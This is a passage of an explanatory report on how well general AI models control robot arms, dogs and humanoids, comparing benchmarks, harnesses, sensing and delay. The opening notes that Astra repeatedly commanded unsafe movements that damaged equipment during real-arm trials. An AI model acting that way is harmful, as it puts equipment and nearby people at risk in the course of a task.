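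Zhang and colleagues' trials on real arms give some reason for caution. The team had also intended to run RoboDojo's real tasks, but stopped because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. The team judged that Astra was more reliable at understanding the tasks than at carrying them out safely.

### Robocurve's trials on real arms

Soon after Astra's release, Robocurve connected it to a pair of real YAM arms made by I2RT. 机器之心 reports that Astra received pictures from above the table and from both wrists, and the arms' position readings. It output the usual seven numbers for each arm. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 8 of 20.

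Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts. It usually found the piece, grasped its knob and carried it close to the slot, but then failed to line it up. The slot may require accuracy to within a few millimetres, whereas an object can be a few centimetres off and still land in a bowl.

Robocurve then tested more models on harder tasks. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general models on six tasks from RoboDojo: stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing bottles upright. They gave every model 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The software limited how far an arm could move in one action, to prevent sudden swings.

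The best models scored between 45% and 48%. Gemini 4 Argon came first, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. That lead is too small to show that Gemini is the better model, because when Leet and colleagues repeatedly resampled the trials, Gemini set a new record in only 45% of cases.

These scores measure partial progress, so they don't mean that the models finished nearly half the tasks. The models fairly rarely completed a task in full. If a robot put three objects into the safe but didn't close the lid, it earned 75%. It kept credit for the furthest stage it reached, even if it later undid its work. Astra graded all the attempts from video, including its own, and human graders would have made Leet and colleagues' result more convincing.

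Weaker models mostly failed because they wasted actions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opus 5 missed about as often as those three, but it took almost seven actions to position the gripper each time, so it often ran out of actions.

The bowl task shows how reasoning can compensate for poor sensing. The bowls were too wide to grasp whole, so the robot had to pinch the thin side of each one. After a successful pinch, the gripper's reading was indistinguishable from its reading when empty. The better models lifted the gripper a little to check whether the bowl came with it. The weaker ones often misread the number and let go of bowls they already held. Five models finished the task in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four in no more than 25%.

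The models could not recover from some mistakes, such as knocking objects off the table, bumping the safe shut too early, or squeezing the curved pen cap so that it shot out of reach. The bottle task was hard partly because the set-up placed the bottles near the limit of the arms' reach and restricted how far the grippers could tilt. In 180 attempts across the nine models, a robot stood one bottle upright six times and never stood up two.

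Leet and colleagues estimate that the best score doubled about every 54 days from July to October 2026, with a 95% range of 36 to 60 days. That pace can't continue for long on this test, because a score of 48% can double only once more before it nears the maximum. The trend also doesn't show how soon a model will finish the tasks reliably, because the last stage of a task may be much harder than the earlier ones, as it was with the puzzle piece.

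Robocurve did not test a specialised robot model on the same tasks, so its results show what general models can do on real arms, but not whether specialised models would do worse.

### Ember-0 and the size of a sample

XDOF's Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks for two YAM arms, has the most attempts per model of the real-robot tests. 量子位 reports that XDOF runs six two-arm workstations in parallel, repeats each task 30 times, and has people label the steps, missed grasps and collisions. The average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. These percentages count finished tasks, unlike Leet and colleagues' scores.

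Many of the tasks require more than placing a rigid object. For example, the robot has to pull a towel to bring a soft toy within reach, tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl, or move a potato crisp without crushing it. The success rate for picking up bread with tongs improved the most, from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to tie a knot in a rope or unfold a T-shirt in this test. Models had previously failed at the T-shirt task 143 times.

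Cloth and rope change shape each time the robot touches them, so a plan made from one picture is soon out of date. These arms also had no sense of touch, and GPT-6.2 Astra took about ten seconds to choose each chunk of movement. 量子位 calls the two successes easy wins but gives no success rate for either task, and one success in 30 attempts would be enough to make GPT-6.2 Astra the first to succeed.

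Chance affects all of these results. If a model has a true success rate p and makes n independent attempts, its measured rate will typically differ from p by about

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For Ember-0, n is 16 × 30 = 480. Using the measured 41.2% for p gives

√(0.412 × 0.588 / 480) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin is 4.4 points either way, roughly 37% to 46%. The same calculation gives a margin of 3.6 points for the earlier 19.6%. The gain of 21.6 points has a margin of 5.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for it.

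With only 20 attempts and the same success rate, the margin of error widens to about 22 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 63%. A model that had doubled its ability might well show no improvement. Halving the margin takes four times as many attempts.

Small samples can still establish large differences. The simple formula is unreliable near 0% or 100%, but an exact calculation puts Astra's true success rate between 75% and almost 100% for the block, and between 1% and 32% for the puzzle piece. Those ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the tasks is real. It would take far more attempts to tell a model that drops one block in twenty from one that drops one in a hundred, a difference that would matter a lot in a factory.

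The margin of error for Ember-0 assumes that the attempts were independent. If one workstation had a slightly misaligned camera all day, its failures would tend to occur together, and the 480 attempts would provide less information than the formula implies. The margin also applies only to these 16 tasks. An 80-point rise on the bread task alone added 5 points to the average, more than the margin of error. A tester who chose 16 other household tasks could get a very different score from the same model without making a mistake.

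### Rankings

Some testers publish rankings rather than success rates. RoboColosseum compares models on real robots and ranks them by Elo rating, which depends on which models beat which. 量子位 quotes Jiafei Duan, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore who helps run it, as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra took first place for the low-cost SO-101 arm within a day. That ranking probably rests on few comparisons, and a model can win most of its comparisons while failing most of its tasks if its rivals fail more often.

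The same caution applies to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines results from many tests into one index. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, put GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second on 23 November, ahead of every specialised policy. Its scale works like this:

odds that A outscores B on the same test = 10^((rating of A − rating of B) / 400)

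GPT-6.2 Astra's rating of 2,051 is about 800 points above π0's, which gives odds of 100 to 1 that Astra would outscore π0. These odds measure how reliably one model outscores another, not how much more capable it is. A model that always scored 31% would have overwhelming odds against one that always scored 30%.

Playground's figures on finished tasks are more informative. On five tests it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. The best general model still finished only one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots.

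Playground calculates that a general model would finish nine in ten tasks within a year if progress continued at the pace since September. That projection depends heavily on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out eight days apart and account for most of the recent rise. If progress instead followed the slower trend of the past two years, the figure would be about a quarter. Playground also suspects that AI companies have begun training general models specifically for robots, which would change what can be inferred from the scores about transfer.

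### What general models can and can't do

The tests use different robots, budgets and definitions of success, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But the kinds of task that are easy are fairly consistent across tests. The table groups results by success rates of roughly 70% or more, between 10% and 70%, and 10% or less.

| General models | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually succeed | Put a block in a bowl | Astra, 19 of 20, real arms |
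| | Pick up, place and stack objects with one arm | Astra, 49 of 50, simulation |
| | Stack bowls | Five models, at least 70%, real arms |
| | Pick up bread with tongs | GPT-6.2 Astra, 90%, real arms |
| Sometimes succeed | Push a T-shaped block into place | Astra, 60%, simulation |
| | Sort objects by a spoken or written rule | Astra, 30%, simulation |
| | Tie a knot, unfold a T-shirt | GPT-6.2 Astra, rates not published, real arms |
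| Mostly fail | Fit a puzzle piece into its slot | Astra, 2 of 20, real arms |
| | Insert tubes into a rack | Astra, 0 of 50, simulation |
| | Pour liquid into a cup | Astra, 4%, simulation |
| | Stand two bottles upright | Nine models, 0 of 180, real arms |

Most tasks in the bottom group require tight tolerances or well-controlled contact, while in the top group the robot can usually miss slightly and try again. Knowledge of the task seldom seems to explain the difference. But several of the failures came from models that are already out of date, and the bread task moved from the bottom group to the top in two months.

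More recent results on a humanoid suggest that some weaknesses persist. Artificial Analysis gave general models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with two three-fingered hands and let them practise and write code before the scored attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

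The part on the cart requires a precise fit, which Astra had rarely managed in September. More time and freedom also seem to help with real robot arms. Leet and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could write its own programs as well as command the arms directly. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of tasks that included assembly, throwing at a target and folding a towel, though runs could take tens of minutes. Xu Huazhe had found the same month that Astra couldn't fold clothes. A towel is easier to fold than a shirt, but Astra also had better tools in Jia and colleagues' study.

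## How much depends on the tools around the model

If better tools helped Astra fold a towel, tools may have contributed to its other successes too. Researchers use the term "harness" for the software that gives a model tools, memory and feedback. A harness might supply the exact position of a cup, carry out a difficult movement, or reset the scene after a failure so that the model can try again. If such help explains most of the success, an ordinary model could be enough for a robotics company with good tools, and general ability would matter less than it appears to from the test scores.

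Researchers have tested how much the tools matter by giving the same model different tools and by giving different models the same tools. The tools and the model each make a large difference.

### The same models through different interfaces

Berman and colleagues at Anthropic published the broadest comparison of tools in July 2026. They tested twelve models from five providers through four kinds of control interface. The model either chose every force or movement itself (direct control), wrote a control program, or gave high-level commands to a network already trained to move. In the fourth interface, the model had to train such a network itself by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), which included defining the reward, the network and the training schedule.

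| Robot | Tasks | Usual number of attempts per model and setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum, one-legged hopper, pinball flippers | Balance, move forward, keep a ball in the air | 35 |
| Unitree Go2, a robot dog with 12 joints | Stand up, balance, walk | 35 |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints | Stand up, balance | 35 |
| Go2 with a ready-made walking policy | Eleven navigation tasks | 100 in all |
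| Franka arm | 40 kitchen tasks from a test called LIBERO | 200 in all |

All of these were simulations, though the researchers also ran some informal trials with a real Go2. They invented the pinball task because pendulums and hoppers probably appear often in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy for the flippers, but it did relatively poorly through the other interfaces. A test with only one interface could therefore have ranked it near the top or bottom, depending on the interface.

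No model got the humanoid up from the floor, though newer Claude models were better at keeping it balanced when it started upright. The robot dog was easier, and several models wrote programs that balanced it for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. But when the starting positions included some with the dog on its back, Claude Opus 4.6 never stood it up.

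With a ready-made walking policy handling balance, the models could complete simple navigation tasks. Claude Mythos Preview did best, scoring 54 out of 100 over the eleven tasks. The models still lost track of the robot's position, and adding a "compass" that gave its heading in degrees improved results in every configuration tested. On the real robot dog, no model completed one loop of an office corridor from vision alone with any harness the researchers tried. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward a reflection of its target table in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

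### Measuring distance

Models also did poorly when they controlled the arm directly. LIBERO consists of simulated tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the objects' coordinates, and issued the usual seven numbers for each movement. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview scoring highest at 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models reached, touched and grasped objects more often than older ones, but they rarely finished the task.

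A small tool raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks from 6% to 32%, or from 3 to 16 successes in 50 attempts. The researchers put a red X on the image from the gripper's camera, and the model could move the X and query the name and distance of whatever was under it. The gain of 26 points has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made little difference, although they contained much the same information as the cursor. A depth map shows thousands of distances, and the model has to find the one it needs, whereas the cursor gives it only the distance to a point it has chosen. This suggests that in many of the failures the model had a plan but measured distances incorrectly. Even with the cursor, though, Mythos Preview failed about two-thirds of the time.

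It would be misleading to credit the cursor with the 13 additional successes, because it doesn't plan or move the arm. The model needed the cursor, but the skill was the model's own. A low score under direct control can therefore greatly understate what a model could do with a simple additional tool.

### Supervising a trained policy

A ready-made movement policy takes over much more of the robot's control. Berman and colleagues paired the models with MolmoAct, a VLA that already did well on LIBERO. MolmoAct proposed each movement, which the general model could accept, adjust or replace. All the general models did far better than when they controlled the robot directly, but substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often overruled MolmoAct when MolmoAct would have succeeded.

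The researchers then built three new tasks from LIBERO scenes, none of which MolmoAct could complete. Opus 4 and 4.1 deferred to it about as often as before, which was now a mistake. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 deferred much less and did better. Only Mythos Preview completed a significant share of the new tasks. Each model had 36 attempts.

Whether a supervisor helps depends partly on how good the policy already is. Let s be the policy's success rate alone, c the share of its successes that the supervisor spoils, and r the share of its failures that the supervisor rescues. Then

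combined success rate = s × (1 − c) + (1 − s) × r

Suppose a supervisor turns a tenth of a policy's successes into failures and three-tenths of its failures into successes. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time falls to 87%, because it has many successes to lose and few failures to fix. With the same supervisor, a policy that succeeds 16% of the time rises to about 40%. This may partly explain why Astra improved π0.5's results in Galbot's RoboDojo trials, where π0.5 alone succeeded about 16% of the time, while the models in Anthropic's study hindered MolmoAct on familiar tasks. Astra is also a stronger model than any in that study.

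Success also depends on how the two models divide the work. 徐 cites tests by SenseTime and other organisations in which Astra gave a VLA one subgoal at a time and the pair succeeded in 5.83% of attempts. When the VLA instead proposed four movements and Astra reviewed them before the robot carried one out, success rose to 25.83% without new robot data or further training. Reviewing lets Astra reject a bad movement, which it cannot do when it only issues subgoals, but at least one of the alternatives must be good.

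Ready-made movements can also hold a model back. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested Astra on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. When Astra chose from predefined movements using text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts on the simpler of two tests. When it steered the arms using camera images, it succeeded in 90% on the harder test, compared with 30% for conventional control software. The tests differed, so the exact size of the gap means little, but its direction counts against the idea that ready-made skills explain Astra's success. A fixed list of movements leaves no room for the small corrections that seem to account for much of what Astra does well.

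### How a coding agent reached 88% on LIBERO

A general model had reached 88.2% on LIBERO six months before Anthropic published its top score of 5.5% under direct control. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's standard software for coding agents, unmodified, and called the system FAEA. The agent read the simulator's documentation, wrote a script that moved the gripper through a series of positions, ran it, and examined the result. If the attempt failed, the agent revised the script and tried again until it succeeded or concluded that more attempts were unlikely to help.

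A better model can't explain the gap, since Opus 4.5 is older than Mythos Preview. The two studies gave their models very different information and very different opportunities:

| | Direct control in Anthropic's study | FAEA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the objects are | The model judges from camera images | The simulator gives exact positions |
| What the model issues | One hand movement at a time | A script for the whole task |
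| After a failure | The attempt counts as a failure | The agent revises the script and starts again |
| How the agent learns the outcome | From images and gripper readings | The simulator also reports whether the task succeeded |
| Tasks | 40, with five attempts each | 120, each until the agent succeeds or gives up |
| Success | 0 to 5.5% | 70.6% within ten attempts, 84.9% with no limit, 88.2% with human tips |

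The percentages for FAEA fit 84, 101 and 105 successes out of 119 tasks, so the researchers apparently left out the one task whose solution they put in the prompt as an example. Human feedback therefore added only four successes, from 101 to 105. For this feedback, the researchers watched videos of the failures and gave the agent general tips, such as keeping the gripper high while it moved and rotating it when it kept hitting things.

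Some of the gap is simple arithmetic. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5.5%, Anthropic's top score, and n = 10, this gives 43%, so ten attempts could raise the score that far without any learning between them. The actual gain would be smaller, because some tasks are much harder than others and repeating a nearly hopeless one adds little. FAEA reached 70.6% within ten attempts. Exact positions, programming and learning from failure presumably explain the remaining gap.

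In one FAEA task, the agent had to put a bowl on a cabinet, but its first script failed to lift the bowl. The simulator's measurements showed that the bowl had moved about five centimetres by the time the gripper reached its target. The agent concluded that the gripper was pushing the bowl away, wrote another script to check where the fingers were relative to the rim, and learned to lower the gripper straight down. It succeeded on the fifth attempt. The general model worked out the cause, but only because the harness supplied measurements that a real robot would have had to estimate from camera images.

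FAEA succeeded 85.7% of the time overall on ManiSkill3, another set of simulated tasks, but it never inserted a peg into a hole, even with exact positions. A specialised policy trained on 100 demonstrations, also given exact positions, inserted the peg 38% of the time. Adding the human tips from LIBERO lowered FAEA's average to 81.4%, mostly because it could no longer plug in a charger. With five attempts per task, the drop could partly be chance, but advice that helps on one test may not be general knowledge about robots.

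FAEA's 88.2% is therefore closer to how often an agent can find a working script than to how often a robot would complete a task on request. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using the system mainly to produce training examples in simulation or as a deliberate planning layer above ordinary controllers. A real robot would also need cameras that locate objects accurately, a way to recognize success, and someone to put objects back in place after each failure.

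### Removing the human-made building blocks

Older code-writing systems such as Code as Policies owed an unknown part of their success to functions that people had written for them. Researchers at Nvidia and three American universities tried to measure that part in *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026). They released 187 simulated tasks but compared twelve models on only seven of them, including stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. Each model had 100 attempts at each task in each setting.

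At the most helpful level, the model was given the exact positions of objects, along with functions that combined many steps into one. At the second level, it kept those functions but had to locate objects through cameras. The third level replaced the functions with their components, and the model had to write the code connecting them. For example, it might call one function to outline a cube in an image and another to solve inverse kinematics. The lowest level also removed the examples showing how to use these component functions.

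Average success fell at each lower level. This supports the charge that earlier studies credited language models with some of the work done by human designers. At the lowest level, with only one chance to write the program, no model matched the human experts, whose programs succeeded 88.5% of the time. The experts, seven of the researchers, had an advantage because they could test and debug their code before it counted. But the models had help even at this level, because trained vision software found the objects and a standard solver computed the joint angles.

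Fu and colleagues then recovered some of the lost performance without restoring the human-made functions. Performance improved most when a model could see the results of its program and try to recover within the same attempt. Text output from the program helped most models. Adding raw camera images lowered performance, but adding text descriptions of what had changed in the images raised it. Given these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro could perform as well with low-level functions as with the convenient ones.

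Newer models may no longer need the descriptions. When Berman and colleagues replaced images with text in manipulation tasks, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse because they were already getting more from the images than the text contained. The two experiments differed, since one added pictures to a programming task and the other replaced the robot's view with text. Still, they suggest that some parts of a harness compensate for a temporary weakness and can hinder the model once it improves.

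The full harness, called CaP-Agent0, also used a library of nine functions, which Gemini 3 Pro had selected from successful programs by all twelve models. For each step, it generated nine candidate programs and used another model call to merge them. The harness matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. When a simulated wheeled robot had to find and pick up a radio, the harness raised success from 24% to 56%, compared with 36% for the human-written program. For a soda can, it raised success from 32% to 72%, the same as the human-written program. Each percentage comes from 25 attempts.

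So removing human-made functions hurts performance, but a general model can replace some of them with its own if the harness lets it keep trying. This takes many more model calls. In this case it is also hard to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because models wrote part of the harness.

CaP-Agent0's results also help explain FAEA's high score. On 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, which rearranges LIBERO's objects or changes its instructions, CaP-Agent0's average success rate was between 12% and 26%, depending on the type of task and change. Like FAEA, it wrote programs and learned from feedback, but it had to find the objects through cameras and could not reset the scene. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differed, but it suggests that programming alone explains little of the gap between 5.5% and 88.2%. π0.5 did better than CaP-Agent0 on two of the three groups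 of tasks when objects had moved, but hardly ever succeeded when the instruction named a different object.

### The same tools with a better model

Success also depends on the model. In *CaP-X*, a small open model called Qwen2.5-Coder stacked cubes in 4% of simulated attempts with functions supplied by people. After reinforcement learning on robot tasks in simulation, it succeeded in 44% with the same kind of tools. On a real Franka arm, its success rate at stacking rose from 12% to 76%, with 25 attempts before the training and 25 after. These results show that a good set of functions is of little use to a model that can't combine them, but they don't show that general ability transfers, because the reinforcement learning was a form of embodied training.

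General models differ just as much, as the gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra on RoboDojo showed.

The most striking claim of this kind comes from Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia and was one of the senior researchers on *CaP-X*. Soon after Astra's release, his laboratory began running its own robot framework on the model. According to 徐, Fan said this raised scores on all the benchmarks to about 99% overnight, but 徐 does not name the benchmarks or the framework, or give the earlier scores.

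The framework may have been one in which the model writes code. Nvidia's GEAR laboratory, which also worked on *CaP-X*, released such a system, ASPIRE, in October. In ASPIRE, a general model writes control code, reads the record of what happened, revises the code and saves verified corrections for later tasks. If Fan was referring to a system like this, Astra had ready-made functions for seeing and moving, and perhaps skills saved from earlier attempts. A score of 99% would then mean that Astra passed nearly all of a particular set of tests with those tools. The score can't be Astra's success rate in robotics generally, since Astra completed at most about three-quarters of its attempts on RoboLab-120 in Nvidia's own study.

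Even so, Fan's statement is poor support for the view that the harness deserves the credit. According to Fan, the laboratory changed the model and kept the harness, so any improvement came from the model. The starting point is unpublished, so the improvement could be unremarkable (if it began at 95%) or extraordinary (if it began at 40%).

### Robots that can already walk

A general model can also build the connection between itself and a robot, which used to be skilled engineering work. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees without robotics expertise to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and gave only one team access to Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in June 2026, in which a researcher helped Opus 4.7 only by plugging in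 a laptop, typing the first prompt and approving the model's commands.

The team without Claude had taken 361 minutes to finish the four tasks that everyone completed, and the team with Claude had taken 181. Opus 4.7 averaged less than ten minutes over three trials. It connected to the camera and the laser scanner, wrote a program to steer the dog, and found a way to track its path. There was only one team of each kind, and robotics experts would have been faster than either, so the exact ratio isn't very meaningful. But the model clearly went from failing at the first step to doing in minutes what took amateurs several hours.

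Opus 4.7 still failed to bring the ball back. It positioned the dog behind the ball but controlled its pushes poorly. A researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball, so the robot and its walking software were capable of the task. Opus 4.7 lacked a program that detected how the ball had rolled and adjusted the next push. Ilie and colleagues think a current Claude model could probably manage this with more time and a better harness. They also note that none of the tasks required the model to control the dog's legs, which the manufacturer's software did.

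Another 2025 test, Butter-Bench by the company Andon Labs, removed almost all the difficulty of movement. Language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through parts of an errand such as delivering butter to someone in an office. The best model scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had the most trouble with planning routes in several steps and understanding what people needed. Because a robot vacuum has no hands and can't fall over, those failures came from the language models rather than from motor control. At the time, this was good evidence against the idea that general models could already plan well and lacked only dexterity.

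The models in that test are now several generations old. By September 2026, Astra was directing a humanoid through a more complicated errand. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a Unitree G1 explores a kitchen it has never seen. Astra chooses where the robot should go to look around, then uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the room. When someone asks for medicine they forgot, the robot consults stored images to work out which drawer to open, fetches the medicine and hands it over, then throws away a drinks carton that has gone bad.

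Astra chooses among five skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer, and picking something out of a drawer. These skills are fairly elaborate. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines up its hand with the handle by sight, hooks the handle, and walks backward. Each skill can retry on its own and returns its result to Astra, which decides what to do next. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot still needs a VLA between a general model and its motor skills, and in these two demonstrations it did not. The older SayCan also chose from a list of skills, but Astra can remember a room, select the exact object in an image, and combine skills in an order that nobody specified.

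Huh and colleagues show two edited successes and report no success rates, so their page doesn't show how often the robot drops the medicine or opens the wrong drawer. 钟宸 (2026), in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统*, notes that the videos run at a fairly high speed and the tidying takes a long time. The robot also doesn't rummage through clutter, as a person tidying a kitchen often would. Butter-Bench's scores therefore can't be compared with HomeBody's videos, though Astra does seem to handle the kind of spatial planning that the 2025 models failed at.

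*ATLAS* (2026), a study unrelated to World Labs' Atlas, divides the work in a similar way. Claude Opus 5.5 directs a G1 that learns from an instruction and a single video of a person to do tasks such as carrying a box or taking a piece of candy from a basket. The robot's trained tracking controller, which the system leaves unchanged, turns the intended motion into coordinated whole-body movements. In July, no general model had been able to stand this type of robot up. By November, one was directing it around a room, though it relied on the tracking controller to keep the robot upright.

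### What the models supplied

The credit divides differently in each case:

| Case | What the general model supplied | What was built in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO, direct control | Finding the object, choosing every hand movement | Conversion of hand movements into joint movements |
| LIBERO with MolmoAct | Accepting, changing or replacing movements | A trained policy that proposed them |
| FAEA | Writing the script, finding the cause of failures | Exact positions, success signal, fresh starts, position control |
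| CaP-X, lowest level | Combining the components into a program | Object detection, inverse kinematics, motion planning |
| Project Fetch | Connecting the sensors, programming the steering | Walking and balance |
| HomeBody | Exploring, remembering, choosing skills and targets | Five motor skills, walking and balance |
| ATLAS | Directing the task | A trained whole-body controller |

Some of the built-in parts weaken the claim that general models can run robots as they are more than others do. Inverse kinematics hardly weakens it, because it requires no learning. Exact object positions weaken it more, because a real robot has to get them from cameras. The controllers that keep a dog or a humanoid upright weaken it most, because they are often products of robot training themselves, even though HomeBody may have removed the VLA from the middle of the system.

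This objection carries less weight for an arm on a table. Astra reliably placed blocks with Robocurve's real arms without any trained controller beneath it. On legged robots, general models have so far succeeded by using existing walking policies. Berman and colleagues note that these policies are already widely available for most commercial robot dogs, so a company putting a general model on one may never have to train its own.

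## Whether speed, touch and cost are lasting limits

General models leave balance to trained controllers partly because they are far too slow to balance a robot themselves. Faster chips would eventually remove the need for those controllers if speed were the only problem, but a slow model may also choose the wrong movement. Researchers can separate the two problems in a simulator by pausing it while the model computes each response. A model that still fails with these pauses and good sensor readings lacks knowledge or skill. Delay, missing sensors and high prices are engineering limits if they are the only obstacles.

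### The arithmetic of delay

Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. In mid-2026, general models that answered without reasoning first gave 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second. The speed-up needed is therefore between

83 / 0.4 ≈ 208 and 83 / 0.2 = 415

times. When Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 reasoned at length first, a typical answer took 15 to 60 seconds, which is 1,200 to 5,000 times too slow.

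Delay matters so much for balance because a fall speeds up as it goes. For a stiff upright body that starts almost at rest, with its weight at height h and gravity g, a small lean grows roughly as

lean after t seconds = starting lean × cosh(t / √(h/g))

The function cosh stays close to 1 at first and then grows exponentially. If the robot's weight is one metre above the floor, √(h/g) is 0.32 seconds. A lean of a tenth of a degree has hardly changed after 12 milliseconds, but it reaches about 1 degree after one second and 26 degrees after two. At 0.4 commands a second, the next command arrives after 2.5 seconds, by which time the robot has fallen.

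An arm bolted to a table can wait if the object it has to pick up is lying still, so Berman and colleagues let the clock run in their arm tests. But a cup that falls from a table 75 cm high hits the floor after

√(2 × 0.75 / 9.8) ≈ 0.39 seconds

A model ten times as fast as the quickest in Anthropic's tests would take 0.25 seconds to answer, leaving the arm 0.14 seconds to reach the cup. The delay a robot can tolerate therefore depends on what happens around it while it waits.

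### Failures with the clock stopped

Several trials show problems besides delay. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, Galbot had Astra plan the whole-body motion of a simulated humanoid on an obstacle course. Each call had to produce 1,625 numbers that fitted together into half a second of walking. Astra's last attempt took 250 calls at an average of 39.86 seconds each, so 30 seconds of motion took about 2 hours and 46 minutes to compute. A specialised planner called PASSAGE needed about 0.08 seconds per call.

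Astra never reached the goal in five attempts. The simulator paused during every call, so slow responses did not cause these failures. Astra's best attempt covered 2.6 of about 9 metres, while PASSAGE finished the course in 13 seconds.

Galbot's researchers saw the same with objects that a robot hand already held. When the hand had to keep turning a cylinder, a policy trained for that task by reinforcement learning stayed on target 77% of the time and Astra 0.5%. Neither dropped a rectangular block, but the trained policy was on target 64% of the time and Astra 4%. Astra held the block securely but hardly moved the hand's fingers to new positions, which continuous turning requires. The trained policies also received different sensor readings and acted more often, so the gap isn't purely due to skill.

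Similar trouble arises with simple grippers when a task requires turning and moving at once. Zhou and colleagues built 36 simulated scenes with easy instructions and awkward geometry, such as carrying a long bar through a narrow opening. Astra completed 4 of them, and 18 when its prompt included demonstrations. The bar doesn't move while the model computes its next action, so delay can't explain these failures. Demonstrations in the prompt do seem to supply some of the missing skill.

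Other evidence suggests that Astra often has enough knowledge to do a task but needs more corrections than a test allows. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that Astra scored 81.9% on RoboDojo when it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps, roughly three times its score with the usual number. Scores on precision tasks rose most. Astra had also studied the test's demonstrations and written itself notes and helper programs, so the result was not zero-shot. The same team found that extra steps could not readily produce success on real robots, because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time.

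### Touch and force

A camera shows a plug at the opening of a socket, but not whether it is sliding in or jammed against the rim. A person feels the difference immediately. A model that receives only images between action chunks has to infer this from how far the plug moved, after the arm has finished pushing.

The spring-like joint controllers make this worse. Suppose the arm pushes with 2 newtons for every millimetre between its actual and commanded positions. If a command ends 5 mm below the top of an object, the arm presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. A wooden block can take that force, but a potato crisp would probably break. When a robot drives a screw, the first sign of a crossed thread can be extra resistance to turning, and the thread may be damaged by the time the problem is visible. When a part has to fit tightly, a slight tilt can wedge it so that pushing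 harder only jams it further. This may be one reason Astra rarely fitted the puzzle piece in Robocurve's trials.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much of this a touch sensor can fix. They chose five simulated tasks, including placing a bottle on a shelf and inserting an HDMI plug, and gave Astra 100 attempts with each kind of information:

| What Astra received | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Camera images | 14% |
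| Touch readings only | 16% |
| Camera images and pictures from the touch sensors | 30% |
| Camera images and forces written as numbers | 50% |
| Camera images, touch pictures and forces as numbers | 48% |

Astra took a rise in vertical force to mean that something was blocking the HDMI plug. It corrected the plug's position and resumed pushing once the force had dropped. Nobody had retrained the model for this. Numbers probably worked better than touch pictures because general models were trained on few such pictures, while physics textbooks explain what a force in newtons means.

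On all eight tasks in the same test, with exact distances and demonstrations as well as touch, Astra succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the best trained policy in the comparison. At least in simulation, then, much of what looked like ignorance of contact was due to a missing sensor. But these tasks let the robot push, then stop while the model processed the reading. When a cup starts to slip, the robot has to respond within a fraction of a second, so a force reading that waits for the model's next turn is used too late.

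Robots without touch sensors can get a little of the same information from how far an arm stops short of its target. RoboColiseum, a simulated test described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, included trials with and without a report of how far each movement missed its target. Without this report, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the time per task rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes.

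### The cost of a run

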